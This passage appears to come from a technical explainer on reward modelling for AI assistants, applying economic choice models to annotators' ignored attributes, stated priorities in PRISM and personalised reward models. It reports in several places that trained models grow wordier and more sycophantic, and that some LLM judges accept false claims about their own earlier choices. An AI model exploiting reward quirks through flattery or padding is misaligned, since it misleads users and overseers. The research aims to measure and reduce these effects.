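| Model and training reward | Quality | Verbosity | Sycophancy | Average words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, before training | 4.24 | 0.53 | 0.06 | 274 |
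| Qwen3-4B, original reward | 4.29 | 0.74 | 0.08 | 331 |
| Qwen3-4B, edited reward | 4.53 | 0.58 | 0.04 | 285 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | 3.85 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 301 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, original reward | 4.02 | 0.70 | 0.11 | 318 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, edited reward | 4.01 | 0.55 | 0.03 | 291 |

Both models were less wordy and less sycophantic when trained with the edited reward than with the original, and quality was higher or about the same. This comes close to the test that Lamparth and colleagues propose, and there is no sign that the models replaced length with sycophancy. The comparison does not separately measure confidence or factual accuracy, which both worsened under the length penalty. The method can edit a reward model's preference for confidence as well as for length, which should make models less likely to replace length with confidence. A developer could check by giving the trained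 models open factual questions and asking how sure they are of each answer.

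## Attributes that choosers ignore

A reward can include every attribute people care about and still have the wrong weights, because the people who made the choices may have ignored some attributes. A shopper may buy coffee without looking for a Fair Trade label, and an annotator may pick a response without checking its facts. Economists call this attribute non-attendance. It differs from the problem of omitted attributes, which the analyst leaves out of the model.

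Suppose that half of the annotators give accuracy a weight of 2 and half ignore it, and that two responses differ only by one unit of accuracy. The attentive half choose the more accurate response with probability σ(2), or 0.88, where σ is the logistic function, and the others choose at random. The more accurate response therefore wins 69 per cent of the time. A single logit fitted to these choices gives everyone a weight of about 0.8, since σ(0.8) is 0.69. No annotator has this weight, and it is lower than the average weight of 1. For a difference of three units, the logit predicts that the more accurate response will win 92 per cent of the time, but the true figure is 75 per cent, and a larger difference would not raise it.

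Non-attendance can also distort the estimated weight of one attribute relative to another. Suppose half the annotators give accuracy a weight of 2 and the other half ignore it, while everyone gives formatting a weight of 1 because it is visible at a glance. The two responses differ by one unit in each attribute. If one response is better in both, it wins 84 per cent of the time. If one is more accurate and the other better formatted, the attentive annotators choose the more accurate one with probability 0.73 and the others choose it with probability 0.27, so each response wins half the time. A single logit fits both results exactly by giving accuracy and formatting the same weight, 0.84, even though the attentive annotators valued accuracy twice as much as formatting.

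Whether the developer should correct this depends on why half the annotators ignored accuracy, which can't be determined from their choices alone. If they don't care about accuracy, equal weights are a rough compromise between the two groups' tastes. If they had no time to check the facts, they probably want accurate answers as much as the other annotators do, and the right weight on accuracy is 2.

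In economics, price is the most awkward attribute for people to ignore. In the earlier travel example, a dollar of fare lowered utility by 0.20 and travellers would pay 20 cents to save a minute. If half of them ignore the fare, the estimated fare weight falls to about 0.10 and the apparent value of a minute doubles to 40 cents. The attentive travellers would still pay only 20 cents, and the others' choices give no evidence of what they would pay.

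### Asking people what they ignored

The simplest way to detect non-attendance is to ask people which attributes they ignored. Hess and Hensher trace this research to *The implications of Willingness to Pay of Respondents Ignoring Specific Attributes* (Hensher, Rose and Greene, 2005), in which people made a series of choices and were then asked whether they had ignored any of the attributes. The model sets each person's weight on an ignored attribute to zero. Models that did not use these answers gave significantly higher estimates of willingness to pay, according to *Stated or inferred attribute non-attendance?* (Mariel, Hoyos and Meyerhoff, 2013). Other surveys may not show this, because ignoring the price inflates the estimates, as in the fare example, but ignoring some other attribute lowers the estimated value of that attribute.

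*Using Eye-Tracking to Account for Attribute Non-Attendance in Choice Experiments* (Van Loo, Nayga and colleagues, 2017) gives several reasons to doubt people's reports of which attributes they ignored. People may not remember how they chose, or may not want to admit that they ignored an attribute they feel they should care about. Asking after every choice relies less on memory, but it tires people and shows them what the researcher is interested in, which may change how they make the next choice. Several studies have also found that attributes people said they had ignored still affected their choices, though often less than they affected other people's. Setting the weights to zero for these people therefore understates how much the attributes matter to them.

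The effect of ignoring an attribute also depends on whether the same people ignore it every time. Mariel and colleagues simulated surveys with four attributes, one of which was ignored in 20, 40 or 60 per cent of the answers. When the same people ignored it throughout, only the estimated weight on that attribute was wrong, but when it was ignored at random across everyone's answers, all the weights were wrong, and the errors grew with the share of answers affected. The model allowed the weight on the attribute to vary between people, so it could represent someone who always ignored the attribute as having a weight near zero, but not someone whose weight changed from one question to the next.

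Adding data on which answers ignored the attribute removed the error in both cases, but the simulated respondents, unlike real ones, reported this perfectly. A standard reward model has less information than the model in the simulation because it pools comparisons without recording who made them. People who ignore an attribute can then distort the other weights even if they ignore it every time, as happened when the weight on formatting fell from 1 to 0.84.

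### Inferring it from choices

A second approach uses only the choices. It is a latent-class logit in which the classes share one set of weights w but differ in which of them are fixed at zero. If τₛ is the share of people in class s and wₛ is that class's version of w, the probability of choosing option i is

P(i) = Σₛ τₛ · exp(wₛ·φᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(wₛ·φⱼ).

Six attributes allow 2⁶ = 64 classes, from people who use all six to people who choose at random. To avoid estimating 63 shares, researchers often assume that people use each attribute independently of the others. If half of people use accuracy and 80 per cent use brevity, then 0.5 × 0.2, or 10 per cent, use accuracy but not brevity. The assumption is doubtful for annotators, since someone in a hurry may ignore several attributes at once.

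The model can place individuals in classes only if each person makes several choices. Suppose the annotators in the earlier example, half of whom give accuracy a weight of 2, each compare ten pairs that differ by one unit of accuracy. Someone who picks the more accurate response nine times has a 97 per cent chance of belonging to the half that values accuracy. The chance is 42 per cent for someone who picks it seven times and about 1 per cent for someone who picks it five times. If each annotator compared only one pair, the data would show only that 69 per cent of all choices favoured the more accurate response, which a single weight of 0.8 explains just as well. Preference datasets that don't identify the annotators have much the same limitation.

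*Inferring Attribute Non-Attendance Using Eye Tracking in Choice-Based Conjoint Analysis* (Yegoryan, Guhl and Klapper, 2018) applied this approach to two surveys of students at European universities. In one, 59 people made 12 choices between coffee makers, and in the other, 70 people made 20 choices between laptops. Each product had six attributes, but most people used only three or four, and hardly anyone used all six. A model that assumed everyone used all six attributes gave biased estimates of the weights and of willingness to pay.

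The two surveys also recorded the students' eye movements. Every student looked at every attribute at some point, including those the model classed as ignored, so people can look at an attribute and still leave it out of the decision. However, more looking was associated with a higher probability of using an attribute.

### Tracking what people look at

Eye tracking records what people look at without relying on their memory or on a model of choice. Balcombe, Fraser and McSorley (2015), in *Visual Attention and Attribute Attendance in Multi-Attribute Choice Experiments*, tracked 40 people during a survey about food labels. They counted an attribute as ignored in a question if a person's eyes rested on it fewer than twice, and as ignored overall if the person ignored it in more than half of the questions. Only a minority of people ignored any attribute overall.

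The attributes people said they had ignored differed substantially from those they had not looked at. Both measures helped to explain the choices, and each added information that the other lacked. The measures can differ because a person may read a price and decide that it doesn't matter, or be swayed by a price and not remember it afterwards.

Van Loo and colleagues tested how much the cut-off matters. Each of 81 coffee buyers made eight choices between two packets of coffee, with the option of buying neither. The packets differed in price and could carry up to four labels. The table shows the share of people who ignored each attribute in more than half of their choices, first under the two-look rule and then under a rule that counts a single look as attention.

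| Attribute | Ignored if looked at fewer than two times | Ignored only if never looked at |
|---|---|---|
| USDA Organic label | 56% | 23% |
| Rainforest Alliance label | 43% | 17% |
| Fair Trade label | 41% | 12% |
| Carbon footprint label | 41% | 16% |
| Price | 12% | 5% |

The estimated share of people ignoring a label thus falls by more than half if one look is enough to count as attention. The tracker also did not reliably identify what people had ignored. Van Loo and colleagues estimated separate weights for attributes people had looked at and attributes they had not, under six versions of the rules. Fair Trade and carbon footprint labels that people had not looked at had no detectable effect on their choices. But even when classed as ignored, a higher price put people off in all six versions, and an organic label attracted buyers in five. People can recognise a familiar logo or a short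 number from the corner of the eye, and eye trackers also make errors.

The study also compared the tracker with a method that uses only choices. That method classes a person as ignoring an attribute if the estimate of the weight they give it is very uncertain relative to its size. For the Fair Trade label, 33 people were classed as ignoring it by the tracker and 15 by the other method. The two methods agreed on 49 of the 81 people, compared with about 45 expected by chance.

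Adjusting for the attributes people had not looked at did not change average willingness to pay by a statistically significant amount, but with only 81 people, a sizeable difference could have gone undetected. For example, the estimated value of the organic label was about $1.20 in the ordinary model and $1.73 in one of the adjusted models.

The adjusted figures also apply only to the people who looked. Under the two-look rule, those who looked at the Fair Trade label would pay about 90 cents for it. If the other 41 per cent didn't look because they don't care, the average for all buyers is about 53 cents. If they missed the label but would value it as much as those who looked, the average is about 90 cents. The choices alone couldn't show which is true, and Van Loo and colleagues point out that eye tracking can't either.

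An attribute's position on the screen also affects how much attention it gets. Ryan, Krucien and Hermens, in *The eyes have it*, tracked the eye movements of 58 people choosing between health programmes with seven attributes listed from top to bottom. They reversed the order of the list for about half of them. Compared with the middle three attributes, people looked at the top two for 30 per cent longer and at the bottom two for 16 per cent less time. They also looked at the option on the left for 16 per cent longer. Some inattention therefore comes from the layout rather than from what people value.

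### Ignored, or just not very important?

The latent-class model can indicate non-attendance where there is none, because its classes allow a person's weight on an attribute to be either zero or a single nonzero value. A person who cares a little about price may fit neither, and if their weight is closer to zero than to the other value, the model will classify them as ignoring price.

Hess, Stathopoulos and Campbell (2013), in *It's not that I don't care, I just don't care very much*, argue that this has inflated many published estimates. They fitted the usual model to data from three case studies, then fitted a second model with both values estimated from the data, so neither had to be zero. The second model fitted clearly better in all three. Its estimated share of people who ignored attributes was far lower, and in some cases zero. Adding continuous variation in the weights to the usual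 model also reduced the estimated share substantially.

Yegoryan and colleagues' model allows for such continuous variation, and it still classed most students as ignoring some attributes. Allowing for differences in taste alone improved the fit more than allowing for non-attendance alone, and the model with both fitted best. After they allowed for taste, non-attendance disappeared for the price of coffee makers and the support offered with laptops, but not for the other attributes. These results partly support both sides, but they don't settle the matter, because the model assumes that the weights of people who use an attribute follow a normal distribution. If many people have small weights, a normal curve may fit them poorly, and the model may class some of them as ignoring the attribute.

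When options differ only slightly on an attribute, it is hard to tell whether someone gives the attribute a small weight or ignores it. Someone with a weight of 0.3 on accuracy picks a response that is one unit more accurate 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for someone who ignores accuracy. It would take about 180 comparisons for that gap to exceed twice its standard error. If the responses differ by ten units, the person with the small weight picks the more accurate one 95 per cent of the time, while the person who ignores accuracy still does so 50 per cent of the time. A survey that includes extreme values of an attribute can therefore distinguish the two with few questions. However, an extreme value may catch the attention of someone who would otherwise have ignored the attribute.

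Varying the effort needed to attend to an attribute may be more useful for training an AI system. Suppose a developer marks the claims that a fact-checker found to be false in each response. Annotators who ignored accuracy because checking took too long should start to consider it, while those who hardly care about accuracy should change their choices little. The developer could then give more weight to the choices annotators made with the marks visible.

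### How annotators read responses

Developers have much less evidence about annotators than economists have about coffee buyers. In *Tracing How Annotators Think*, de Langis, Walker and colleagues (2025) recorded how 300 people read 1,000 pairs of AI responses from a widely used preference dataset. Each person judged ten pairs, and three people judged each pair. The text was blurred except around the mouse pointer, so the path of the mouse showed roughly which words a person read and for how long. The resulting dataset is called PreferRead.

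Annotators often decided before they had finished reading. They rarely skipped words at the start of a response, but skipped more and more towards the end. On average, they skipped 21.7 words in the response they rejected and 15.6 in the one they chose. De Langis and colleagues suggest that people recognise a poor response early and stop reading. Some annotators may also have rejected a response because they had not reached its best part. Nobody controlled how much of each response a person read, so the recordings are consistent with both explanations.

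Annotators who agreed with each other had read 58 per cent of the words, and those who disagreed had read 57 per cent. (Nobody reaches 100 per cent, because readers pass over words such as "the" too quickly for the system to count them.) De Langis and colleagues conclude that skimming does not necessarily make the labels worse. But agreement is a weak test of label quality. If a response has a serious error in its last paragraph and all three annotators stop reading before it, they may agree completely and all be wrong. The reward model will then learn that such errors don't matter, and checking agreement between annotators won't reveal the problem.

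Annotators who reread parts of the text agreed with each other more often. Those who went back and forth between the two responses agreed less often, probably because they were undecided. The mouse method itself may have led people to skip more, because it made reading take more effort. Some participants in a pilot study complained that it slowed them down.

PreferRead measures which words people skipped, but an attribute usually doesn't correspond to particular words. The price on a packet of coffee is in one place, and a person either looks at it or doesn't. The accuracy of a response depends on claims throughout the text, and an annotator can read all of them without considering whether they are true. An annotator can also notice that a response is too long without reading any of it. The annotators gave one main reason for each choice, such as that the response was more accurate or more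 concise, but this doesn't show which other attributes they considered.

Studies with eye trackers have a similar gap. In *Gaze Patterns Predict Preference and Confidence in Pairwise AI Image Evaluation* (Papadopoulos, Navaneethan and colleagues, 2026), 30 people made 1,800 choices between pairs of AI-generated images. About a second before they pressed the key, their eyes moved towards the image they would choose. A model using how long and how often they had looked at each image, but not where they looked last, predicted 68 per cent of the choices. People switched between the images more often when they were unsure. The study analysed which image people looked at, but not which parts of it they examined, such as a badly drawn hand or an object that the prompt had asked for.

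In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) tracked how 24 people read and compared AI responses. They also found different reading patterns for preferred and rejected responses. Participants could skip up to 15 of the 45 prompts if they felt they didn't know enough to judge the answers. Other developers could copy this option, which gives annotators who can't assess accuracy an alternative to choosing on style.

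To measure non-attendance to accuracy directly, a developer could pair a correct response with a copy that contains a false claim, placing the same claim near the start of the copy in some pairs and near the end in others. Suppose annotators chose the correct response 80 per cent of the time when the error came early and 55 per cent when it came late. They would evidently care about accuracy but often miss late errors. If both figures were close to 50 per cent, position would not explain the result, and the developer would need to check whether the annotators recognised the claim as false.

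### Explaining a choice that one did not make

If reading behaviour doesn't reveal which attributes annotators used, asking them may not either. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, had 50 people compare pairs of AI responses and explain each choice on the next page. In four of each person's comparisons, 200 in all, that page presented the rejected response as the one they had selected. Participants raised no objection to 91 per cent of the swaps, and 39 of the 50 missed all four. Psychologists call this choice blindness, and earlier experiments found it in choices between photographs of faces.

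In one comparison, both responses explained why Lucifer is called the morning star. The participant chose a response about the planet Venus and was then shown the other response in its place, which says that Lucifer is itself a planet. The participant praised this response as specific and accurate. Some other explanations fitted the original choice, even though the participant had not reported a swap, and others were too vague to fit either response in particular. Forty per cent of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, for instance when they answered questions at the end, so some who appeared not to notice may have noticed and said nothing.

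A missed swap does not measure non-attendance. The participants chose before the swap, with both responses in front of them, and may have weighed every attribute carefully. Half a minute later they could have forgotten which of two unfamiliar texts they had picked, or trusted the page over their own memory. The experiment therefore supports a narrower conclusion than Wu's, which is that annotators' preferences are unstable. Showing people the same pair again on another day would test whether the choices themselves are stable.

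The experiment is more informative about explanations. People who can justify a choice they never made can presumably also name attributes that played no part in a choice they did make. LLM judges may have the same problem. Wu told 15 language models, all now superseded, that they had preferred the response they had rejected. Nine almost always corrected this false statement when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. When the first answer had contained only the choice, some accepted the false statement far more often. DeepSeek-R1's acceptance rate rose from 1.5 to 51.7 per cent.

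### Confirming what the model inferred

Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, use people's explanations in a way that allows for some of these errors. Their program shows people what it has inferred from each choice and lets them correct it. Someone who picks a film that is both funnier and more violent than the alternative may like humour, violence or both. The program might propose that the person loves humour and likes action, and the person can remove the statement about action. By removing it, the person reports non-attendance for one choice, which is more specific than a general statement of priorities in a survey.

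To produce a short list of attributes, a language model generates reasons for choosing each option in many pairs and condenses them into named attributes, such as emotional depth for films. The model then compares options on each attribute. From these comparisons, the program finds the direction in a text-processing network's 4,096 internal numbers that corresponds to each attribute, so it can describe any option with ten scores instead of 4,096 numbers.

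The corrections influence the weights without determining them. The program averages a person's answers about each attribute into a provisional weight w̄, and chooses the final weights w to minimise

−log-likelihood of the choices + (λ/2)‖w‖² + (m/2)‖w − w̄‖².

The second term discourages large weights, and the third pulls the weights towards the person's own account, with a strength set by m. If someone keeps removing statements about action but always picks the film with more action, the choices will eventually outweigh the corrections. This avoids the main fault of the older surveys, which set a weight to zero because a person said they ignored the attribute.

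Wojtowicz and colleagues tested the method on 450 people who judged moral dilemmas and 449 who chose films. Each person made 20 choices. One group only chose, a second could keep or remove each of three proposed statements after every choice, and a third could change each statement on a five-level scale. The table shows how much better the models predicted choices not used to fit them.

| Change to the model | Moral dilemmas | Films |
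|---|---|---|
| Ten named attributes in place of ten random directions | +8.1 points | +6.8 points |
| Adding keep-or-remove corrections | +4.5 points | −0.7 points |
| Adding corrections on the five-level scale | +2.3 points | +2.6 points |

The named attributes helped more than the corrections did, but they were compared with random directions, which are easy to beat. In a stricter comparison, the named attributes predicted about as well as the ten directions along which the options vary most for films, and better than them for dilemmas. Corrections helped most after the first few choices, when the program had little other information, and their advantage shrank with more choices.

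For films, the keep-or-remove corrections did not improve the predictions, yet people clearly preferred the description of their tastes that included them. They may have accepted statements that sounded plausible, much as Wu's participants accepted choices they had not made. A developer should therefore judge such a method by how well it predicts new choices, not by whether annotators approve of its description of their tastes.

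No annotators have yet used the method to compare AI responses, but Wojtowicz and colleagues generated a list of 15 attributes for such responses, including conciseness, structure and depth. These attributes captured only 6 per cent of the variation between responses and overlapped more than the ten-attribute lists for films and dilemmas, which captured about 15 per cent. Low coverage matters because an annotator can correct an inference only if the attribute behind it is on the list. Asking about accuracy after every comparison might make annotators start checking facts. A developer might welcome that effect, but in a survey of coffee buyers, prompting people to consider an attribute would distort the result because shoppers don't face such questions in a supermarket.

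## Stated priorities and individual weights in the PRISM ratings

People are unreliable at reporting which attributes they ignored, but many AI assistants still have a settings page where users can describe what they want, such as accurate or creative answers. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, tested whether people who call an attribute important also reward it when they score actual answers.

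They used PRISM, a public dataset from late 2023. Participants first used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how important it was that an AI model's answers were factual, helpful, well written, safe and creative, reflected their values, and covered several viewpoints. They then held a median of six conversations each. Up to four models answered the opening message of a conversation, and the participant gave every answer a score from 1 to 100. Chen and colleagues analysed 29,347 answers from 21 models, scored by 1,396 people. (Economists use "stated preference" for choices between hypothetical options, which resemble PRISM's scores more than its sliders.)

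The sliders don't distinguish people well, because nearly everyone wants a helpful and factual assistant. The average importance rating was 90 for helpfulness and 89 for factuality, compared with 54 for reflecting one's values. Chen and colleagues therefore turned each person's seven ratings into relative priorities by subtracting that person's average and dividing by their standard deviation.

### Comparing answers to the same message

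To find out what people rewarded, the researchers fitted a linear regression:

score = conversation constant + β·x + model constant + position constant + error

Here x holds 12 attributes that a program measured in the text, and β holds their weights. The conversation constant absorbs whatever the answers in a conversation have in common, such as a hard question or a generous rater, so only differences between answers to the same message affect β. The other constants account for each model's general quality and the answer's position on the screen.

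Seven of the 12 attributes were rough text measures of the qualities on the sliders. The survey did not cover the other five, which included length. The table gives the change in score when an attribute rises by one standard deviation.

| Attribute measured in the text | Quality on the sliders | Change in score |
|---|---|---|
| Length | none | +5.56 |
| Similarity to the user's message | helpfulness | +3.69 |
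| Refusals and phrases such as "as an AI" | none | −2.14 |
| Lists and headings | none | +1.93 |
| Absence of defects such as broken-off sentences | good writing | +1.58 |
| Words of caution | safety | +0.05 |

The model and position constants alone explained 19.5 per cent of the variation within conversations. Adding the seven text measures raised this to 22.6 per cent, and adding the five other attributes instead of the text measures raised it to 23.1 per cent.

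The estimated weight on length applies to short answers and may not hold for long ones, because PRISM instructed its models to stay under 50 words and the median answer had 57. People also perceived longer answers as more factual and as covering more viewpoints, so the weight probably includes some of the value of the extra content, as in the earlier example of length and thoroughness.

### Three ways to measure an attribute

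Chen and colleagues then asked whether people who gave an attribute a higher priority also had a larger weight on it. The answer depended on how they measured the attribute.

The text measures were crude; the one for factuality, for example, counted numbers and capitalised words. After each conversation, participants had rated their favourite first answer on the seven qualities. The second method combined all 12 text attributes, weighted by how well they predicted these ratings. The third method ignored the text and used other participants' average ratings of the model that wrote the answer. The researchers built the second and third methods using data from half of the participants and tested them on the other half.

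The table shows how many points the weight on an attribute rises, on average, when a person's relative priority for it is one standard deviation higher.

| Measure of the attribute | Used alone | Used with the other two |
|---|---|---|
| Single text measure | 0.08 | 0.00 |
| Combination of text attributes | 0.42 | 0.33 |
| Other people's perception of the model | 0.93 | 0.85 |

People who gave safety a high priority thus tended to score a model higher if other people found it safe, but they did not give higher scores to answers with more words of caution. The difference between the first and third measures was statistically clear, but the second was not clearly different from either. Even the effect of 0.93 is modest compared with the 5.56 points for length.

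Chen and colleagues consider four explanations for the weak link with the text measures and say that several may be true at once. People may not know what drives their own scores. The text measures may not capture what people mean by words such as "factual". The third measure may do better only because it averages many people's perceptions, or because it reflects general quality. People's weights may also change with the topic, so no single priority could describe them.

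The second explanation has strong support. The text measure of factuality had almost no relation to perceived factuality (a standardised coefficient of 0.01), so its failure is weak evidence about whether people know what they value. As with the noisy accuracy grades discussed earlier, measurement error biases an estimate towards zero. The third explanation also has some support, because people's perceptions of a model on the seven qualities had an average correlation of 0.92. But general quality can't explain the whole result. After the researchers removed the part that the seven qualities shared, the link was still 0.29, and it disappeared (−0.06) when they paired each priority with the wrong quality. The weight on length also varied with topic, and was 1.68 points higher in conversations about controversial subjects than in ones with no set theme.

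### Asking for shorter or longer answers

Participants could also comment on each conversation in their own words. Under a rule-based classification of these comments, 7 per cent of participants asked for shorter answers and 24 per cent for longer ones. These requests did correlate with the weight on length. The weight was 0.78 points lower when a person's comments on other conversations leaned one standard deviation further towards shorter answers, and 0.68 points lower when only comments from earlier conversations were used. If the relationship is linear, someone who asked for shorter answers in all their other conversations would have a weight about 6 points lower, enough to cancel the average preference for length.

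The rules missed roughly four requests in five, so these figures are approximate. Requests had no detectable relation to the weight on length in the conversation they were about, although one would expect the closest match there. Perhaps people complain about length when all the answers are too long, in which case differences in length between them matter less.

Relative priorities added no detectable information about the weight on length once the model included these requests. The requests may have done better just because they were about length, which the sliders never mentioned, so this result does not establish that developers should ask about concrete features instead of abstract qualities. Chen and colleagues recommend testing direct questions about length. A fair comparison of the two kinds of question would ask the same people both how important brevity is to them and how long they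 want their answers to be.

### How many choices it takes to learn one person's weights

Economists usually infer differences in taste from people's choices rather than from importance ratings. They do this by fitting a mixed logit. Like the latent-class model of non-attendance, it works best when each person makes several choices, so the surveys described in the previous section asked each person for between 8 and 20.

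Even 20 choices say only a little about any one person, so economists combine them with what they know about everyone else. Suppose the weight on accuracy has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5 across people, and one person's own choices suggest a weight of ŵ, with an error variance of s². If both distributions are roughly normal, the best estimate of the person's weight is

1 + k(ŵ − 1), where k = 0.25 / (0.25 + s²).

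The factor k moves the estimate towards the average, and moves it further when the person's choices are less informative. Statisticians call this shrinkage. If each comparison is between two responses that differ by one unit of accuracy, a person with a typical weight picks the more accurate one 73 per cent of the time, and s² is about 1/(0.73 × 0.27 × n) after n comparisons. This makes k approximately n/(n + 20). For someone whose own choices suggest a weight of 2, the estimate is 1.2 after 5 comparisons, 1.5 after 20 and 1.8 after 100. Reaching the same k takes more comparisons when there are more attributes to estimate. The shrunken estimates also vary less than people's actual weights, so the estimated distribution is a better measure of how much tastes vary.

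Chen and colleagues fitted a linear regression whose weights vary between people and between one person's conversations, the counterpart of a mixed logit for scores. They divided each score by the person's usual spread of scores, so that people who use the whole scale would not appear to have stronger tastes. On the adjusted scale, the average weight on length was 0.23, with a standard deviation of 0.17 between people and another 0.17 between conversations. If these differences follow a normal distribution, about 9 per cent of people generally prefer shorter answers, and people prefer them in about one conversation in six. Differences between people were also statistically clear for refusals, defects in the writing, lists and headings, and the density of numbers and names. A second method that makes fewer assumptions was too imprecise to confirm the difference for length.

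The researchers could detect that tastes differ but could not tell who had which taste. When they split each person's conversations in half and estimated the weights separately, the two sets of estimates had an average correlation of just 0.02. Their simulations predicted a correlation this low with so few conversations, even when the differences are real. For length, the expected correlation between halves was 0.044, which implies a k of about 0.08 for the full history. By the same calculation, raising k to one half would take around 60 conversations per person, about ten times as many as PRISM has.

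The last test was whether any personal information helped predict which of two answers a person would score higher. A single model for everybody was right 65.8 per cent of the time.

| Change to the model | Change in accuracy (percentage points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Requests about length and similar comments from other conversations | +0.13 | 0.02 to 0.24 |
| Liking for particular AI models in other conversations | +0.13 | −0.04 to 0.30 |
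| Priorities, with other people's perceptions of the models | +0.02 | −0.11 to 0.17 |
| Individual weights from other conversations | −0.02 | −0.18 to 0.14 |
| Priorities, with the text attributes | −0.23 | −0.45 to 0.00 |
| Demographics and experience with AI | −0.55 | −0.85 to −0.26 |
| A more flexible model, still the same for everybody | +1.11 | 0.73 to 1.52 |

The individual weights slightly improved predictions of the scores, but not of which answer would score higher. Developers of reward models for data like PRISM would therefore have gained much more from improving the shared model than from personalising it.

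### Reward models with a weight vector for each user

Several teams have nevertheless built personalised reward models, with much more encouraging results. In all of their models, the attributes φ are the same for everyone, each user u has a separate list of weights w_u, and the reward is w_u·φ. The models differ in where the attributes come from and how the weights are restricted.

In *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) trained a neural network to learn the attributes and the annotators' weights together. For a new user, they keep the attributes fixed and estimate only the weights, using ordinary logistic regression. In the main test, each artificial user liked or disliked each of 13 simple attributes, such as the number of adverbs. After ten comparisons, the model predicted about 70 per cent of a new user's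 choices. Adjusting only the final layer of an ordinary reward model did no better than leaving the model unchanged, which suggests that a network trained on pooled data may never learn the attributes on which people disagree.

*FaST* (Thonet, Kruszewski and colleagues, 2025) starts from named attributes instead. GPT-4o reads a short questionnaire and proposes 20, such as how humorous an answer is, and a small language model scores every answer on each. The user, also simulated by GPT-4o, picks the best of three or four answers to each question, and a conditional logit (called the McFadden choice model in the paper) turns the picks into 20 weights. On a set of general-knowledge questions, weights fitted to 50 picks predicted 75 per cent of a user's other choices, compared with 72 per cent for a standard reward model fitted to the same picks and 25 per cent for guessing. With only 16 picks,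 the 20-weight model was almost as accurate. Both models used one person's data, so the comparison shows that named attributes help when data is scarce, but not that personal weights beat shared ones.

*LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) requires each user's weights to be positive and add up to one, which keeps the estimates stable. But with a single shared attribute, the model can't represent both a user who likes it and one who dislikes it, so it needs a second attribute that is the reverse of the first.

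Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, remove this restriction and write each user's weights as

w_u = w̄ + δ_u

where w̄ is common to everyone and δ_u is the user's own deviation. They penalise the squared size of the effect that each δ_u has on the reward. This does the same job as shrinkage in a mixed logit, since a squared penalty is equivalent to assuming that deviations follow a normal distribution around zero. An economist would estimate the spread of that distribution, whereas Eldagla and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty by testing predictions on held-out data.

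They also found an error in the code published with LoRe. The code stored the preferred answer as plain text but the rejected one as a list, with brackets and quotation marks, so the reward model could identify the preferred answer by its lack of brackets. When they corrected the error, the model's accuracy fell from about 98 to 59 per cent.

### Gains by number of comparisons

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, also used shared attributes and individual weights. Their method selects each question to reveal as much as possible about the user's weights, and 15 questions selected this way revealed as much as more than 40 random ones. The table lists their simulated users beside the real users in Eldagla and colleagues' study, who came from Community Alignment, a dataset that records each annotator's choices. The two outcomes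 are on different scales, so only the direction of the effect is comparable.

| Comparisons from a new user | Simulated users: personalised answer preferred to the ordinary one | Real users: accuracy of individual weights compared with shared weights |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 77% | −1.2 points |
| 10 | 83% | −1.1 points |
| 20 | 85% | – |
| 25 | – | −0.3 points |
| 50 | – | −0.5 points |

Five comparisons were already useful for the simulated users, but individual weights never helped for the real users, and with five or ten comparisons they mostly fitted noise. Shared weights beat the original reward model by 2.9 points for the same people. Eldagla and colleagues found no reliable benefit from individual weights in PRISM either.

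A shortage of data explains part of this, especially in PRISM, but individual weights also did not help to predict the choices of the 37 Community Alignment users who had made at least 250 comparisons each. The method can find personal tastes when they are strong enough. When the researchers planted opposite preferences in the PRISM data for two groups of users, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 per cent, with 15 comparisons per user in both cases.

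The kind of disagreement probably matters more than the amount. Suppose two responses differ by one unit of a single attribute. In one population, half the people give that attribute a weight of 1 and half a weight of −1. A model with one shared weight is right 50 per cent of the time, while a model with individual weights is right 73 per cent of the time. In another population, the weights are 2.5 and 0.5. The spread is the same, but everyone leans towards the same response, so using individual weights doesn't change which response the model predicts. Simulated users tend to resemble the first population, because researchers assign them likes and dislikes at random. PRISM's participants are closer to the second, at least for length, where roughly nine in ten lean the same way.

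The responses differ as well. Thonet and colleagues' questionnaire offers a choice between, for example, a playful answer for a child and a detailed one for an expert, so the options differ in ways that people's tastes do. PRISM's answers came from 21 models of varying quality, so people with different tastes may still make the same choice, such as rejecting an answer that breaks off in mid-sentence. Economists design their surveys to avoid such obvious choices because they reveal little about trade-offs.

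Eldagla and colleagues took their attributes from a reward model trained on pooled preferences. If Barreto and colleagues are right that such a model fails to learn what people disagree about, the method may also have missed some real differences in taste.

A small study by Shenfeld and colleagues comes closest to testing designed choices on real people. They asked 28 volunteers to make 15 comparisons each, then showed them 15 pairs of answers, with one in each pair from GPT-4o and the other adapted to the volunteer's estimated weights. The volunteers preferred the adapted answer 67 per cent of the time (95 per cent interval 57 to 77). But they may have shared some tastes that GPT-4o did not serve. Showing each volunteer an answer adapted to someone else would have separated the effect of shared tastes from that of individual adaptation.

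### Returning to the same people

Judging personal weights by how well they predict choices between existing answers may understate their value. If one person gives accuracy five times as much weight as another, both will choose the more accurate of two otherwise equal answers, but models trained for each of them could balance accuracy and brevity differently. In *PRISM-X*, Kirk, Leqi and colleagues (2026) tested trained models directly. Two years after the original study, they brought back 530 of its participants, who talked to four models without knowing which was which.

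The first model was an ordinary Llama model with 8 billion parameters. The second was the same model after Direct Preference Optimization on everyone's PRISM ratings. The third had the same kind of training but also learned a short code for each participant, built as a weighted combination of components shared by all users. The fourth received a written description of the participant, based on demographics or on a summary of the person's earlier ratings and conversations.

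Participants preferred both models trained on PRISM to the other two, but the personal codes brought only a marginal gain over training on the pooled ratings. This agrees with Chen and colleagues' result, although both studies rely on the same limited data about each person, and tastes may have changed in two years. Kirk and colleagues also point out that pooled training can partly personalise a model, because people with different tastes ask different questions and the model learns what users like in answers to each kind of question.

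Both kinds of training made the model wordier, more sycophantic and more likely to seek a relationship with the user. Participants rewarded these traits in short conversations but might not want them in the long run. Estimating each person's weights more accurately would not solve that problem.

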